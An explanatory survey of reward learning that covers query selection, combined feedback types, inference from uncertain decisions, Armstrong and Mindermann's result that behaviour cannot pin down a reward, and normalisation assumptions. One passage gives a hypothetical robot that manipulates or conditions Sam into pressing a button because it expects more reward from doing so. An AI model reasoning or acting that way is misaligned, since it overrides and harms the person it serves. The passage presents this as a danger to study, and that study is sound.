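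In their simulations, the method learned good behaviour from fewer questions than competing methods. Its questions were also easier to answer because they showed paths that differed substantially in cost to the user. But the learner must find the best path for any set of weights, which can be difficult. Finding the pair with the highest regret is also a hard optimisation problem, so the researchers sample sets of weights and compute their best paths in advance.

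### Asking only about differences between policies

The person does not have to compare two optimal paths to help the learner choose between them. Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, allow other questions too, including numerical ratings of single states. Their method repeats these steps:

1. The learner draws several rewards from its current belief and finds a good policy for each.
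2. It selects the two policies whose difference in return is most uncertain.
3. It asks the question whose answer should provide the most information about that difference.
4. It updates its belief, and from time to time its list of policies.

They give the example of a robot that collects food for a person and can ask the person to rate each item. It has time for only four steps, and just two routes could be optimal. Both collect a cherry and neither reaches a pear, but one collects an apple and the other some corn. The difference in return is

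(cherry + apple) − (cherry + corn) = apple − corn.

The robot therefore needs only two ratings, for the apple and the corn, instead of four.

An ordinary information-gain rule could ask about the least useful items first. Suppose the learner's beliefs about the four values are independent normal distributions, with variance 100 for the cherry and the pear, 4 for the apple and 1 for the corn. Suppose also that each rating's error has variance 1. Rating the cherry would provide 3.3 bits about the reward, while rating the apple would provide only 1.2. But rating the cherry would leave the variance of the difference between the routes at 5, while rating the apple would reduce it to 1.8.

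Lindner and colleagues considered choosing questions that give the most information about which policy is optimal, but found two problems. Tracking a probability for every policy is usually impossible, and the learner could waste questions on policies with almost equal returns. Their method avoids both problems by measuring the differences in return between policies on a short list. If the list does not include a good policy, however, the learner may only find out which of several poor policies is best. They report that the method matched or outperformed earlier approaches with significantly fewer questions in simulated tasks, including driving and the control of moving bodies.

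### Knowing when to stop

A learner may have a good policy long before it can prove that the policy is good. Regan and Boutilier studied this problem in *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (2012). Their learner chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over the rewards that remain possible. For a learner choosing a policy, this worst-case regret is what Lazzati and Metelli later called uninformativeness.

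Regan and Boutilier compared two ways of choosing questions. One halves the widest remaining range of possible reward values, and the other uses the current solution to decide which rewards to ask about. In randomly generated problems, questions based on the current solution led to a near-optimal policy after fewer than 50 answers, which is fewer than one per unknown reward parameter. The learner needed more answers to prove that the policy was near-optimal.

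The researchers could see how good the policy was because they knew the true reward. A real learner can calculate only the worst-case regret, so it has to keep asking questions until that falls to an acceptable level. The rule that halves the widest range can choose questions without this calculation, and *Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* suggests doing it only after every few questions to save time.

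### Combining different kinds of feedback

If no question of one kind can remove the ambiguity that matters, the learner needs another kind of feedback. Skalse and colleagues proved that combining two sources that cannot be ranked by ambiguity leaves less undetermined than using either alone. Each source distinguishes a pair of rewards that the other does not, and a reward remains possible only if it fits both sources, so each source rules out something that the other leaves open.

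For example, suppose A has three direct exits as well as the door to B. The worst exit is worth 0, the best is worth 10, and the middle one is worth either 4 or 6. A person who never errs can supply two kinds of data:

- **Choices between lotteries over complete routes** show whether a coin toss between the best and worst exits is better than the middle one, and so whether the middle exit is worth 4 or 6. But they cannot show whether the 9 for the route through B comes from entering B or from leaving it.
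- **Comparisons of fragments** can show this. For example, the person can say whether entering B alone is better than taking the middle exit. But the fragments have the same ranking whether the middle exit is worth 4 or 6.

A learner with both kinds of data can answer both questions.

With unlimited data, adding a second source does not help if the learner could already compute that source's output from the first. For example, watching a Boltzmann-rational person with a known β adds nothing to noisy comparisons of complete routes in the same environment.

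Most data sources within one environment leave similar ambiguities about the reward, which is easy to overlook. A project that collects both demonstrations and route comparisons may seem to have two independent checks on the reward, even though neither distinguishes the true reward from the rival. To tell the two rewards apart, the project would need single-step questions or a second environment, like those that Villin and colleagues select by information gain.

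The learner can also use one source to learn some parts of the reward and ask people about the rest. In *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), a robot shows people pairs of routes that differ in the features whose importance is still unclear. The robot assumes in advance which features people will pay attention to in each question. If people also react to other features, the robot could attribute their answers to the wrong feature.

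### Choosing whom to ask

People may also differ in how reliably they answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes methods that give each annotator a separate β and choose the question and the annotator together. One way to measure the value of a comparison is its Fisher information, which shows how precisely repeated answers would determine an unknown quantity. If two options differ by d, and p is the probability that the person picks the better one, the Fisher information about d is

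β² p(1 − p).

Suppose one annotator has β = 0.5 and a more reliable one has β = 2. When the difference d is 4, an answer from the less reliable annotator contains about 20 times as much information about the size of d, because the more reliable one almost never makes a mistake. When d is 0.5, the more reliable annotator's answer contains about 13 times as much. A learner that only needs to know which option is better should prefer the more reliable annotator in both cases.

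### Few queries or unlimited data

The theorems about unlimited data do not show which kind of feedback is best when the learner can make only a few queries. Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, studied both unlimited data and limited queries for four kinds of feedback: demonstrations, comparisons of routes, corrections of a robot's route, and emergency stops. An emergency stop shows that the robot would have done better to stay where it was than to continue.

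They assume that people never err and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features. Let w be the weights and Φ(ξ) the discounted feature totals for route ξ. If the person prefers ξ₁ to ξ₂, the weights must satisfy

w · (Φ(ξ₁) − Φ(ξ₂)) ≥ 0.

Each such constraint cuts away part of the feasible set, so its remaining volume measures how much ambiguity is left.

With unlimited data, comparisons leave the smallest volume because they can cover any two routes. An optimal demonstration shows that the best route beats every alternative from the same start, but it doesn't rank the alternatives, such as the direct exit and the window in the earlier example. Corrections compare only routes with the same start, and an emergency stop compares only two ways of continuing the same route. Comparisons leave a strictly smaller volume than another kind of feedback only if they supply at least one preference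 that the other feedback doesn't already imply.

With five queries, demonstrations left the smallest volume. A comparison gives only one constraint, but a demonstration shows that the chosen action was at least as good as the alternatives in each state it visits. With four actions per state, a demonstration through five states can give 15 constraints.

Larian and colleagues also varied the number of randomly chosen queries from 1 to 20 in one small grid with two unknown weights. Demonstrations left the smallest average volume at every query count. Comparisons started far behind but came close after about 15 queries. Corrections and emergency stops improved more slowly because new ones often repeated similar constraints. The experiment counted every piece of feedback as one query, although a demonstration may take a person much longer than a comparison.

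### A teacher who knows the answer

Larian and colleagues then designed a method called HSCOT for choosing feedback across several environments. It first lists every constraint that feedback in the training environments could supply. It then repeatedly selects the environment that adds the most uncovered constraints, until the selected environments cover the whole list. Finally, it chooses individual pieces of feedback within those environments in the same way.

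The researchers tested HSCOT in two sets of 50 small grid environments, one of simple grids and one of mazes with lava. All the environments in a set shared the same reward weights, and actions had deterministic results. In each set, the researchers used 40 environments for teaching and the other 10 for testing. They compared HSCOT with choosing the same number of feedback items at random, and repeated the experiment ten times.

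In the simple grids, HSCOT led to zero regret in the test environments with every kind of feedback, while random selection led to much more. In the lava mazes, HSCOT's average regret was close to zero. In one set of mazes that the paper shows in detail, regret was zero for demonstrations, comparisons and corrections but 0.188 for emergency stops. HSCOT also needed feedback from only a few environments. With demonstrations, it used an average of 4.3 simple grids and 5.5 lava mazes, compared with 5.2 and 7.1 for random selection.

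The lava mazes show that the best kind of feedback also depends on the task. With randomly chosen queries, emergency stops led to lower regret than comparisons. Lava matters most to the reward, and people tend to stop the robot just before it enters the lava, whereas two random routes rarely differ in how much lava they cross.

In HSCOT, a teacher who already knows the true reward chooses feedback to convey it. The results therefore indicate the most that a learner could achieve with the same budget. The difference between teacher and learner can be large. In the earlier example, a person switched routes when the chance of an open door reached 5/9, and a learner needed ten walks to locate this point to within about a thousandth. A teacher who knows the answer needs only two walks, with chances of 0.555 and 0.556.

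### How chance changes the ranking

Larian and colleagues rank comparisons highest, which seems to conflict with Skalse and colleagues' finding that noiseless comparisons can be too weak to determine an optimal policy. The two results differ in whether the outcomes of actions are certain.

When each action has a certain outcome, choosing an action and then a way to continue is the same as choosing a complete route. Anyone who can rank all the complete routes from the starting point can therefore find the best one. Larian and colleagues rely on this when they treat every constraint from a demonstration as a special case of a comparison between routes, and their experiments contain no chance outcomes.

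When outcomes depend on chance, choosing an action can mean choosing a lottery, like the coin toss between the best and worst outcomes. Choosing the toss over the middle outcome gives information that a noiseless ranking of the three outcomes cannot, so in this case a demonstration adds information even if the learner already has every comparison between outcomes. Comparisons would keep their advantage only if the learner let people compare lotteries or whole policies.

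Having only a few features also makes comparisons in the grids more informative. Suppose a person would rather cross two white squares than three grey ones, but would rather cross four grey squares than three white ones. Ignoring discounting, a white square must be between 1.33 and 1.5 times as bad as a grey one. Comparing many routes that combine the same few features can reveal the relative sizes of the features' rewards, even though each answer only ranks two routes. This wouldn't work with three outcomes that have nothing in common.

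### Learning from uncertain decisions

Laidlaw and Russell (2021), in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning*, show how much people can reveal by choosing under uncertainty. They consider decisions with two options, such as whether an emergency doctor should treat a patient for a heart attack. Let c be the loss from treating a patient who is not having a heart attack, 1 − c the loss from failing to treat one who is, and q the probability, given the test results, that the patient is having a heart attack.

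Treating the patient has an expected cost of (1 − q)c, and not treating them has an expected cost of q(1 − c). A doctor who minimises the expected cost therefore treats the patient when

q ≥ c.

If the doctor starts treating patients when the probability reaches 10 per cent, c is 0.1. This means the doctor considers a missed heart attack nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

If the test results always settle the diagnosis, q is always 0 or 1. Every doctor then treats exactly the patients who need it, whatever their c, so no number of decisions can reveal c. Likewise, no one would quarantine a traveller after a perfectly accurate negative test, but the decision about a traveller with symptoms and no test result shows how someone weighs public health against freedom of movement.

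The learner needs to see cases close to the point where the person changes their mind. Suppose that, for each side of c, a random case has a probability of at least p_c ε of falling within ε of c on that side. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner can then estimate c to within ε from

log(2/δ) / (p_c ε)

decisions. This is the number needed to make it likely that at least one case falls close to c on each side. If all values of q are equally common, p_c is 1, and the learner needs 369 decisions to find c to within 0.01 with 95 per cent confidence. If cases near c are a tenth as common, it needs about 3,700. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

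If such cases are rare, a small error in c also matters less, because the learner would decide differently from the doctor only when q fell between the true and estimated values of c. The only cases that an error affects are therefore ones that would have improved the estimate, and they stay rare as long as the robot sees the same mix of patients. The error matters more if borderline cases become common, for instance because the robot works in a hospital that cannot run the same tests.

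The method can also allow for some mistakes by the doctor. Suppose the doctor looks only at blood pressure and heart rate. If the learner has this information, it can use the probability based on those two measurements and needs about the same number of decisions. Otherwise, it needs further assumptions, and the number of decisions in the guarantee grows with 1/ε² instead of 1/ε.

The analysis assumes that the learner knows how test results relate to heart attacks, and that the doctor cares only about expected cost. Laidlaw and Russell acknowledge that people may not follow expected utility theory. They also analyse only single decisions, although they expect the advantage of uncertainty to extend to longer tasks.

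A learner that can choose its questions may need far less data. It could ask whether the doctor would treat a patient with a 50 per cent chance of a heart attack, then continue with new questions, halving the range of possible values for c with each answer. If the answers are reliable, six questions are enough to find c to within 0.01, compared with 369 observed decisions. But people may respond differently to a described risk than to one they face in practice, so Laidlaw and Russell suggest that watching real decisions could show more accurately what people want.

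## What can no amount of observed behaviour settle?

The methods described so far all assume that the learner knows how a person's wants lead to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They prove that an observer who knows everything a person would do, but not how rational the person is, cannot rule out any reward. They also argue that preferring simple explanations does not solve the problem.

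### Splitting behaviour into wants and a planner

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward R and a planner p. The planner takes a reward and produces a policy:

π = p(R).

The planner covers everything about how well or badly the person pursues the reward, including biases, false beliefs and weakness of will. A planner-reward pair (p, R) is compatible with a policy if the planner produces that policy from that reward. The analysis assumes that the observer knows the environment and the person's whole policy, which rules out any shortage of data. Watching the person for longer would then teach the observer nothing, because every action is already predictable.

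Suppose Sam eats a sweet whenever there is a bowl of them on his desk. The table gives four explanations.

| Explanation | Reward for eating | Reward for abstaining | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam wants the sweet | 1 | 0 | Takes the action with the higher reward |
| Sam wants to abstain but is weak-willed | 0 | 1 | Eats any sweet within reach, and otherwise takes the action with the higher reward |
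| Sam dislikes sweets and acts against his own wants | −1 | 0 | Takes the action with the lower reward |
| Sam has no preference | 0 | 0 | Eats the sweet whatever the reward |

All four predict exactly what Sam does. People might seriously suggest either of the first two. The last two are far-fetched, but Armstrong and Mindermann show that explanations like them exist for any policy. A rational planner also fits any policy if the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. Armstrong and Mindermann call these contrived pairs of planner and reward degenerate.

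The general theorem is that every reward is compatible with every policy. This is true because a planner could follow the observed policy whatever the reward is. The feasible set therefore contains every reward, including the exact opposite of the true one.

A learner that works with probabilities has the same difficulty. The probability of the observed policy, if the reward is R, is

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p),

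where the sum runs over all planners. The learner cannot calculate this without first deciding how likely each planner is. Suppose it considers each planner exactly as likely as the planner that does the reverse. Then P(π | R) equals P(π | −R), and Sam's behaviour cannot change the odds between a reward and its opposite. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without some further premise.

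### Why new environments do not help

In the earlier example, locking a door helped distinguish two rewards because the learner knew how the person would respond under each one. If the planner is unknown, the learner can explain any response under either reward by assuming a different planner.

For example, if someone moves the sweets to a cupboard and Sam doesn't fetch them, he may like sweets but not enough to get up, or he may give in to temptation only when the sweets are in front of him. If he buys a box with a time lock and puts the sweets inside, most people would take this as good evidence that he wants to eat fewer of them, but he might instead enjoy the wait, or want the sweets and wrongly believe that they are dangerous. These explanations seem strained only because of what we already believe about people.

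The opposite reward does not even need a new story for each environment. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(−(−R)) = p(R).

This holds in every environment, so even if (p, R) is correct, (−p, −R) always makes the same predictions.

Armstrong and Mindermann contrast this with the ambiguity Amin and Singh described, which is either harmless or disappears once the learner has seen optimal behaviour in enough environments.

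Watching for longer becomes useful again once the learner limits which planners are possible. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) considers planners that may have false beliefs or give in to temptation. In one example, a simulated person walks to a doughnut shop twice and a vegetarian café once. A model without temptation infers that the person prefers doughnuts and treats the café visit as random. The paper's model, which includes temptation, assigns a probability of 0.59 to the person preferring the café. The two models reach different conclusions from the same three walks because they allow different planners.

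False beliefs can also explain behaviour. In another of their examples, someone takes a long route that passes a closed noodle shop. This person may be avoiding the doughnut shop, or may want noodles and not know that the noodle shop is closed. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how far behaviour can reveal an agent's model of the world. It examines which actions an agent might take in a changed environment, given all the models that fit its past behaviour, rather than trying to identify a single model.

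### How much a robot could lose

Suppose a robot decides each morning whether to put sweets on Sam's desk. If Sam wants them, putting them out is worth 1 and keeping them away is worth −1. If he wants to abstain, the values are reversed. A robot that puts them out with probability q has an expected loss of

- 2(1 − q) if Sam wants the sweets, and
- 2q if he wants to abstain.

The two losses always add up to 2, so the larger one is at least 1. The most cautious robot, which tosses a fair coin, has a worst-case loss of 1, half that of the worst possible robot.

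The general version of this result comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. They study a robot that receives a reward signal which may differ from the true reward in any way at all. For every policy π, they prove that

worst-case regret of π ≥ ½ × (largest worst-case regret of any policy).

The proof pairs each possible reward with its mirror image, which gives a high value wherever the original gives a low one. Any policy's returns under the two rewards add up to a fixed total, so a policy that does well under one does badly under the other. Armstrong and Mindermann apply the result to human behaviour, which they treat as a signal of the person's reward that an unknown planner may have distorted. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives a similar example in which the true reward may be for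 being in either of two places. With no discounting, no policy does better than alternating between them, which loses half of the attainable value.

The robot that tosses a coin doesn't need to watch Sam at all. In Lazzati and Metelli's terms, Sam's behaviour is as uninformative as no data, because it leaves the worst-case loss unchanged. That worst case covers every conceivable reward. A robot with sensible expectations about people would usually do much better, but only because those expectations supply information that Sam's behaviour can't.

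The danger grows if the robot can take over people's behaviour, for instance by manipulation or drugs, a case Armstrong and Mindermann consider. Suppose Sam's real wants are hard to satisfy, and satisfying them could yield a reward of at most 10 over the next 1,000 steps. The robot could instead condition him to press a button at every step, which would yield 1,000 if the conditioned Sam really wants to press it and 0 if he does not. If the robot thinks there is only a 2 per cent chance that he does, it expects 20 from conditioning him and 10 from leaving him alone. It therefore conditions him, and most likely destroys everything he cares about.

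### Adding a preference for simplicity

When several explanations fit the same evidence, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a principle known as Occam's razor. This seems promising here because a planner that always does the opposite of what someone wants looks contrived.

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. A learner could then give shorter explanations a higher probability, for instance by halving the probability for each extra bit. They show that degenerate pairs score almost as well as any explanation can:

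1. Take the simplest pair that is compatible with the person's policy.
2. Add an instruction to apply its planner to its reward. The program now produces the policy.
3. Add another short instruction that turns the policy into a degenerate pair. For example, the planner could be "follow this policy whatever the reward", with a reward of zero everywhere.

If the simplest pair takes a million bits and the added instructions take 200, the degenerate pair takes at most 1,000,200 bits. The same method produces a reward for doing exactly what the person does, paired with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It also produces the opposite of that pair. Adding two minus signs turns any pair (p, R) into its opposite, (−p, −R).

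The proof assumes a programming language in which such instructions are short. A language is c-reasonable if the instructions add at most c bits. The proof needs some assumption of this kind because someone could invent a language in which the single digit 0 stands for the correct explanation of Sam and every other explanation takes billions of digits.

The proof shows that degenerate pairs are close to the simplest, but not that one of them is the simplest. This could matter because, if each extra bit halves a pair's probability, a pair that is 10 bits shorter is about a thousand times as likely.

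Preferring the shorter description does little to help us choose between a reward and its opposite. A program that finds the largest number in a list is about as long as one that finds the smallest, and a table of costs is as long as a table of rewards. Even if one pair of program and table is slightly shorter, we have no reason to think that it describes what the person wants.

Changing the measure of simplicity does not seem to help either. Some degenerate pairs are slow to run because the planner must consult the whole policy once for each available action. But Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that these pairs still rank among the simplest when running time is counted, provided the planner can read the program that computes the reward. Penalising only complex rewards, or only complex planners, fails because each degenerate pair has either a trivial reward or a trivial planner. Requiring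 the reward and planner to be equally complex would exclude the standard examples, but the learner could still divide the states in two and use a different degenerate explanation for each part.

### Could the intended explanation still be the simplest?

Choosing the shortest explanation would solve the problem if it were also the one people consider reasonable. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that it is not, and they give three reasons.

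A full explanation has to describe every bias precisely. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods. The explanation must include the size of this bias for each person and product, and the reason it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Judgements about which behaviour is irrational also differ between cultures and individuals, and some people change their minds after hearing an argument. Choosing one of these judgements seems to require information that the behaviour does not contain. Finally, philosophers and economists have long looked for a simple way to work out from people's behaviour what they want, without finding one.

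*Preferences and biases, the information argument* argues that a person's preferences and biases together contain more information than their complete policy, so the extra information has to come from somewhere else.

A serious objection is that these arguments show the intended explanation is complex, but not that it is more complex than its rivals. Every degenerate pair contains the person's whole policy, which is very complex. Suppose the shortest program for Sam's policy works by simulating his wants and his weaknesses. A degenerate pair would then need this simulation plus a few instructions to disguise it. The intended explanation would therefore be slightly shorter, and a strict search for the simplest explanation would find it.

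The point about information does not settle the matter either, because the shortest description of something can contain more information than the thing itself. For example, the shortest way to describe a list of the first thousand square numbers is to state the rule, which also determines the 1,001st. In the same way, the shortest description of Sam's behaviour might also determine what he wants.

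Another part of the objection is that the argument would prove too much, because it would apply equally to physics. Physicists explain events by laws and starting conditions, but they could instead propose a law that the recorded events happen whatever the starting conditions. If such degenerate explanations do not make simplicity useless in physics, it is unclear why they should make it useless here.

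*Strong implication of preference uncertainty* explains why having two theories that fit the same observations can matter for preferences when it doesn't for physics. If someone claims that invisible angels push every particle exactly as general relativity predicts, no experiment could refute the claim, but engineers could use either theory because both give the same predictions. Two accounts of a person's preferences can also give the same predictions, but a machine that maximises one may act very differently from a machine that maximises the other. A comment on the post gives the example of heroin. People who try it may go on to behave as though they want it, so a machine might conclude that everyone wants heroin and that not trying it is a mistake.

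This explains why a wrong answer would be more harmful in the case of preferences, but it does not show that the simplest answer is wrong, so the conjecture is still open. However, the objection also assumes, without proof, that the shortest program for human behaviour splits into a planner and a reward where people separate mistakes from wants. Brains may not be organised that way. Even if they are, the opposite planner-reward pair differs in complexity by only a few bits.

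### What the reviewers said

The published conference reviews of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* concern an earlier draft, but some of their criticisms still apply. One reviewer complained that the paper made strong claims about human behaviour without experiments on people. The reviewer also pointed out that existing methods often perform well enough despite the ambiguity.

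The lack of experiments matters for the conjecture, which depends on how complex human biases are, but not for the theorem that every reward fits every policy, which is true whatever people are like. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that existing methods can work well on many well-specified problems. A route planner can treat drivers as roughly rational because most drivers want to arrive sooner. The same assumption is much less safe in Evans and colleagues' example of someone who smokes every day and wishes they could stop.

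Another reviewer argued that Everitt and colleagues had already proved the first theorem, with a corrupted reward signal in place of the planner. That criticism seems fair, and the paper's main new contribution is its result about simplicity. The reviewer also objected that the draft assumed, without justification, that human biases are complex even for someone who already knows the policy. The authors' reply convinced the reviewer, who raised the paper's score.

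The reviewer also wanted a limit on the constant that measures how much complexity the added instructions contribute, since "among the simplest" means little if the constant is large. The later text doesn't give a limit, and instead counts a language as reasonable if its constant c feels low enough.

### How people manage to understand each other

People routinely work out what others want, and they often agree. Evans and colleagues showed 120 people a character who walked towards a vegetarian café but stopped at a doughnut shop on the way, or who took a longer route that bypassed the shop. The participants had already seen two walks that suggested the character preferred the café. They gave the highest ratings to explanations in which the character gave in to temptation or avoided it, as did the computer model.

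Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the theorem applies to human observers too, so agreement among them does not refute it. If people reach the same conclusions from behaviour that fits every reward, they must share premises that did not come from the behaviour, which Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions. One might be that people who go out of their way to avoid something tempting would prefer not to have it.

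Agreement on how to interpret behaviour shows only that people share assumptions, not that the assumptions are true. People may also agree less widely than they seem to. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations for the same behaviour. A learner that copies one group's judgements would also copy its assumptions, including any that the group has never stated.

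### Ambiguity with a known planner

Knowing the planner removes most of this ambiguity, but for some people it still leaves too much. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) studies people who don't discount rewards by the same factor at every step. Psychologists have found that people often discount hyperbolically, giving a reward t steps away a weight of, for example, 1/(1 + t). This weight falls by half over the first step but by only a third over the second. As a result, people can change their minds as a reward gets closer.

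Skalse and Abate illustrate this with a gym membership. Buying it is worth −1, exercising is worth −16, and enjoying the benefits afterwards is worth 30. Going home is worth 0. Before she buys the membership, a person values the whole plan at

−1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1,

so she would like to buy it and exercise. Once she has it, she values exercising at −16 + 30/2 = −1, so she would rather go home.

Her behaviour depends on how she deals with this conflict. A resolute person follows the original plan. A naïve person buys the membership, expecting to use it, and then goes home. A sophisticated person foresees this and doesn't buy it. With exponential discounting, the three types behave identically.

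Even if the learner knows that she is sophisticated, discounts in exactly this way, and chooses noisily with β = 1, we can construct a rival reward that fits her behaviour perfectly.

| | Original reward | Rival reward |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the membership | −1 | −1 |
| Exercising | −16 | −1 |
| Enjoying the benefits | 30 | 0 |
| Value of exercising, once she has the membership | −1 | −1 |
| Value of the whole plan to a robot with γ = 0.9 | 8.9 | −1.9 |

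Under both rewards, she buys the membership 27 per cent of the time and, if she has it, exercises 27 per cent of the time. But a robot that discounts exponentially with γ = 0.9 would recommend the gym under the original reward and going home under the rival. The rival reward makes exercising 15 better and the benefits 30 worse. These changes cancel for her because she gives the next step half the weight of the present one, but not for the robot, which gives it a weight of 0.9.

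Skalse and Abate prove that this problem is widespread. They assume that the process always ends within a fixed number of steps, since the total value of rewards under hyperbolic discounting could otherwise be infinite. In nearly every such environment, each reward function has another that leads to the same behaviour but has a different optimal policy under exponential discounting. This holds unless the person's discount for the first step matches γ. Even then, the problem arises in some environments unless the rest of the person's discounting matches too.

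They also describe exactly what remains undetermined for naïve and sophisticated people. Two rewards produce the same behaviour if and only if the values they give to actions differ by the same amount for every action in a given state. These values are calculated using the person's own way of discounting and planning. This is a version of potential shaping, but unlike in ordinary shaping, the change has no simple formula. For resolute people, whose choices can depend on how much time has passed, the full description is still unknown.

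This result is much milder than Armstrong and Mindermann's. The learner does find out that, for someone who already has the membership, exercising is worth 1 less than going home. A new environment can reveal more. Suppose the gym starts selling the same benefits without the exercise, for a fee worth −1. She would value this at −1 + 30/2 = 14 under the original reward and at −1 under the rival, so her response would almost certainly show which is correct. No such experiment exists when the planner is unknown.

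A person may want to exercise before she buys a gym membership and not want to afterwards. Her behaviour reveals both preferences, but not which one a robot should help her satisfy, so even a learner that identified her reward exactly would have to decide which to serve.

### When a better question will not help

The query-selection methods in the previous section cannot resolve this kind of ambiguity. If the planner is unknown and the rival explanation of Sam is (−p, −R), every choice he makes is equally likely under both explanations, so the information gain about which one is correct is zero. A learner could still ask questions that improve its predictions of what Sam will do next, but it would be no closer to knowing whether to put out the sweets.

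Before collecting more data, a project can check whether a rival explanation, with a different planner and a different reward, predicts the same answer to every question on the list. If one does, the project needs another kind of input.

One possibility is behaviour in tasks where the learner already knows the reward. In *Supervised Reward Inference*, Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) start from Armstrong and Mindermann's result and train a system on many examples of behaviour paired with the correct reward, so that it learns to predict the reward directly from behaviour, without a model of how people plan. They prove that, under standard assumptions, its predictions become as accurate as the behaviour allows with enough data. The kind of behaviour must also stay the same between training and use. Someone might pay Sam to solve puzzles and learn how his mistakes relate to his aims,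 but this would be little help in working out whether he wants sweets if he makes different mistakes with food. The experimenter also has to assume that Sam wanted the payment.

An observer could also look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player who has a strong hand and stays in the game. She may want to win money and judge from her cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to please her opponent by losing to him, and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Her action is the same in both cases, although the two rewards are exact opposites. If she were a computer program, her code might show whether she was looking at the cards or at the opponent. But the observer would need to know what each part of the code represented, and a brain has no labels that provide this information.

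### Do people's own reports escape the problem?

Asking Sam what he wants does not settle the question either. Speaking is also something he does, so his answer is part of his policy and the theorem applies to it too. If he says he wishes he ate fewer sweets, he might still want them and only be trying to seem healthy. Someone who always acts against his own wants might also always say the opposite of what he wants.

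A learner needs a model of how a person's reports relate to what they want, just as it does for their actions. Even an honest report can mislead a learner that doesn't know what the person believes. Suppose Sam rates a cereal bar highly because he thinks it contains no sugar, when it actually contains a lot. A learner that assumes he knows the ingredients may conclude that he likes sugar.

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies feedback from people whose beliefs about an AI system's behaviour may be wrong. The paper assumes the learner knows how these beliefs affect the feedback. It calls a model of these beliefs complete if every reward change that leaves the feedback the same also leaves the true returns the same. This has the same form as Skalse and colleagues' test for whether data is sufficient. If the model is complete, the feedback determines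 the returns, but the learner has to get the model from a source other than the feedback.

Reports can still make the missing assumption easier to state. To learn what Sam wants from his eating, a learner needs to know how temptation, habit and false beliefs affect each of his choices. If it learns from what he says instead, it might assume only that he usually tells the truth about his wants when he is calm and has nothing to gain by lying. People can examine and dispute that assumption more easily than one hidden inside a model of his choices.

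Armstrong and Mindermann cite research showing that people's statements about their own values can change with the order of the questions. If Sam says before lunch that he wants to give up sweets and after lunch that he doesn't, the learner needs a rule for deciding which answer to believe.

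## Which assumptions can fill the gap?

A learner needs an assumption to decide which of Sam's answers to believe, and it cannot infer that assumption from his behaviour. To recover a single reward, it also needs assumptions that resolve milder ambiguities, such as potential shaping. There are four kinds of assumption, which differ in content and in how someone could discover that they are wrong.

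| Kind | Example | Ties it can break | Could behaviour refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Quitting is worth 0 in every state | Shaping | No, because some reward still fits any behaviour |
| Restriction on the reward | The reward depends only on the state | S′-redistribution and some or all shaping | Sometimes, if no permitted reward fits |
| Anchor from outside the behaviour | In this task, the person wants money | Ties involving biases or beliefs | Rarely, but other evidence might |
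| Normative assumption | Regret signals a mistake | Ties between a reward and its opposite | No, although it may lead to contradictions |

### Normalisations

Fixing the reward of one anchor action in each state, as econometricians do, removes the ambiguity due to shaping. Kang explains how the other rewards follow when β = 1 and the anchor is worth 0:

1. The log odds between each action and the anchor give the difference between their values.
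2. The value V of each state satisfies V(s) = γE[V(S′)] − log π(anchor | s), where S′ is the state that follows the anchor action. There is one such equation per state, and together they have exactly one solution.
3. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from an action's value leaves its reward.

In Rust's study of bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine, and the analyst takes the cost of this as given. Suppose a depot manager replaces a new engine in 10 per cent of months and a worn one in 50 per cent. Keeping either engine means having a worn one next month, and replacing either means having a new one. When we compare the manager's log odds for the two engines, the values of next month therefore cancel:

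(running a new engine) − (running a worn one) = 2.2 + (replacing a new engine) − (replacing a worn one).

If replacement always costs 3, setting that cost to 0 makes every reward in the analyst's model 3 too high. This is harmless in a process that never ends, and the analyst correctly concludes that a worn engine costs 2.2 more per month to run. But suppose the depot sells the engines it removes, and a new one sells for 2 more than a worn one. The true difference is then 4.2, but the analyst still estimates 2.2. The manager should accept an offer to make a worn engine run like a new one for 3 a month, but the analyst would advise against it.

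Rawat and Rust cite another convention, from van der Laan and colleagues (2026), who assume that some known policy has an expected reward of zero in every state. If that policy keeps or replaces the engine with equal probability, the same data imply a third value for the difference, 1.1.

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation, not a restriction, because it does not limit the preferences the model can represent. This is consistent with Rawat and Rust's warning about anchors. The convention is harmless when shaping would not affect the decision, or when the anchor really is worth the same in every state of a process that never ends. Otherwise the convention is a factual claim, which the depot's accountant is better placed to make than a statistician who has seen only the manager's choices.

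Sometimes the setting makes an anchor plausible. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues (2026) of people reading fiction in instalments. The researchers assume that quitting has zero value, both immediately and later. The value of having reached the end of an episode is then minus the logarithm of the probability of quitting there.

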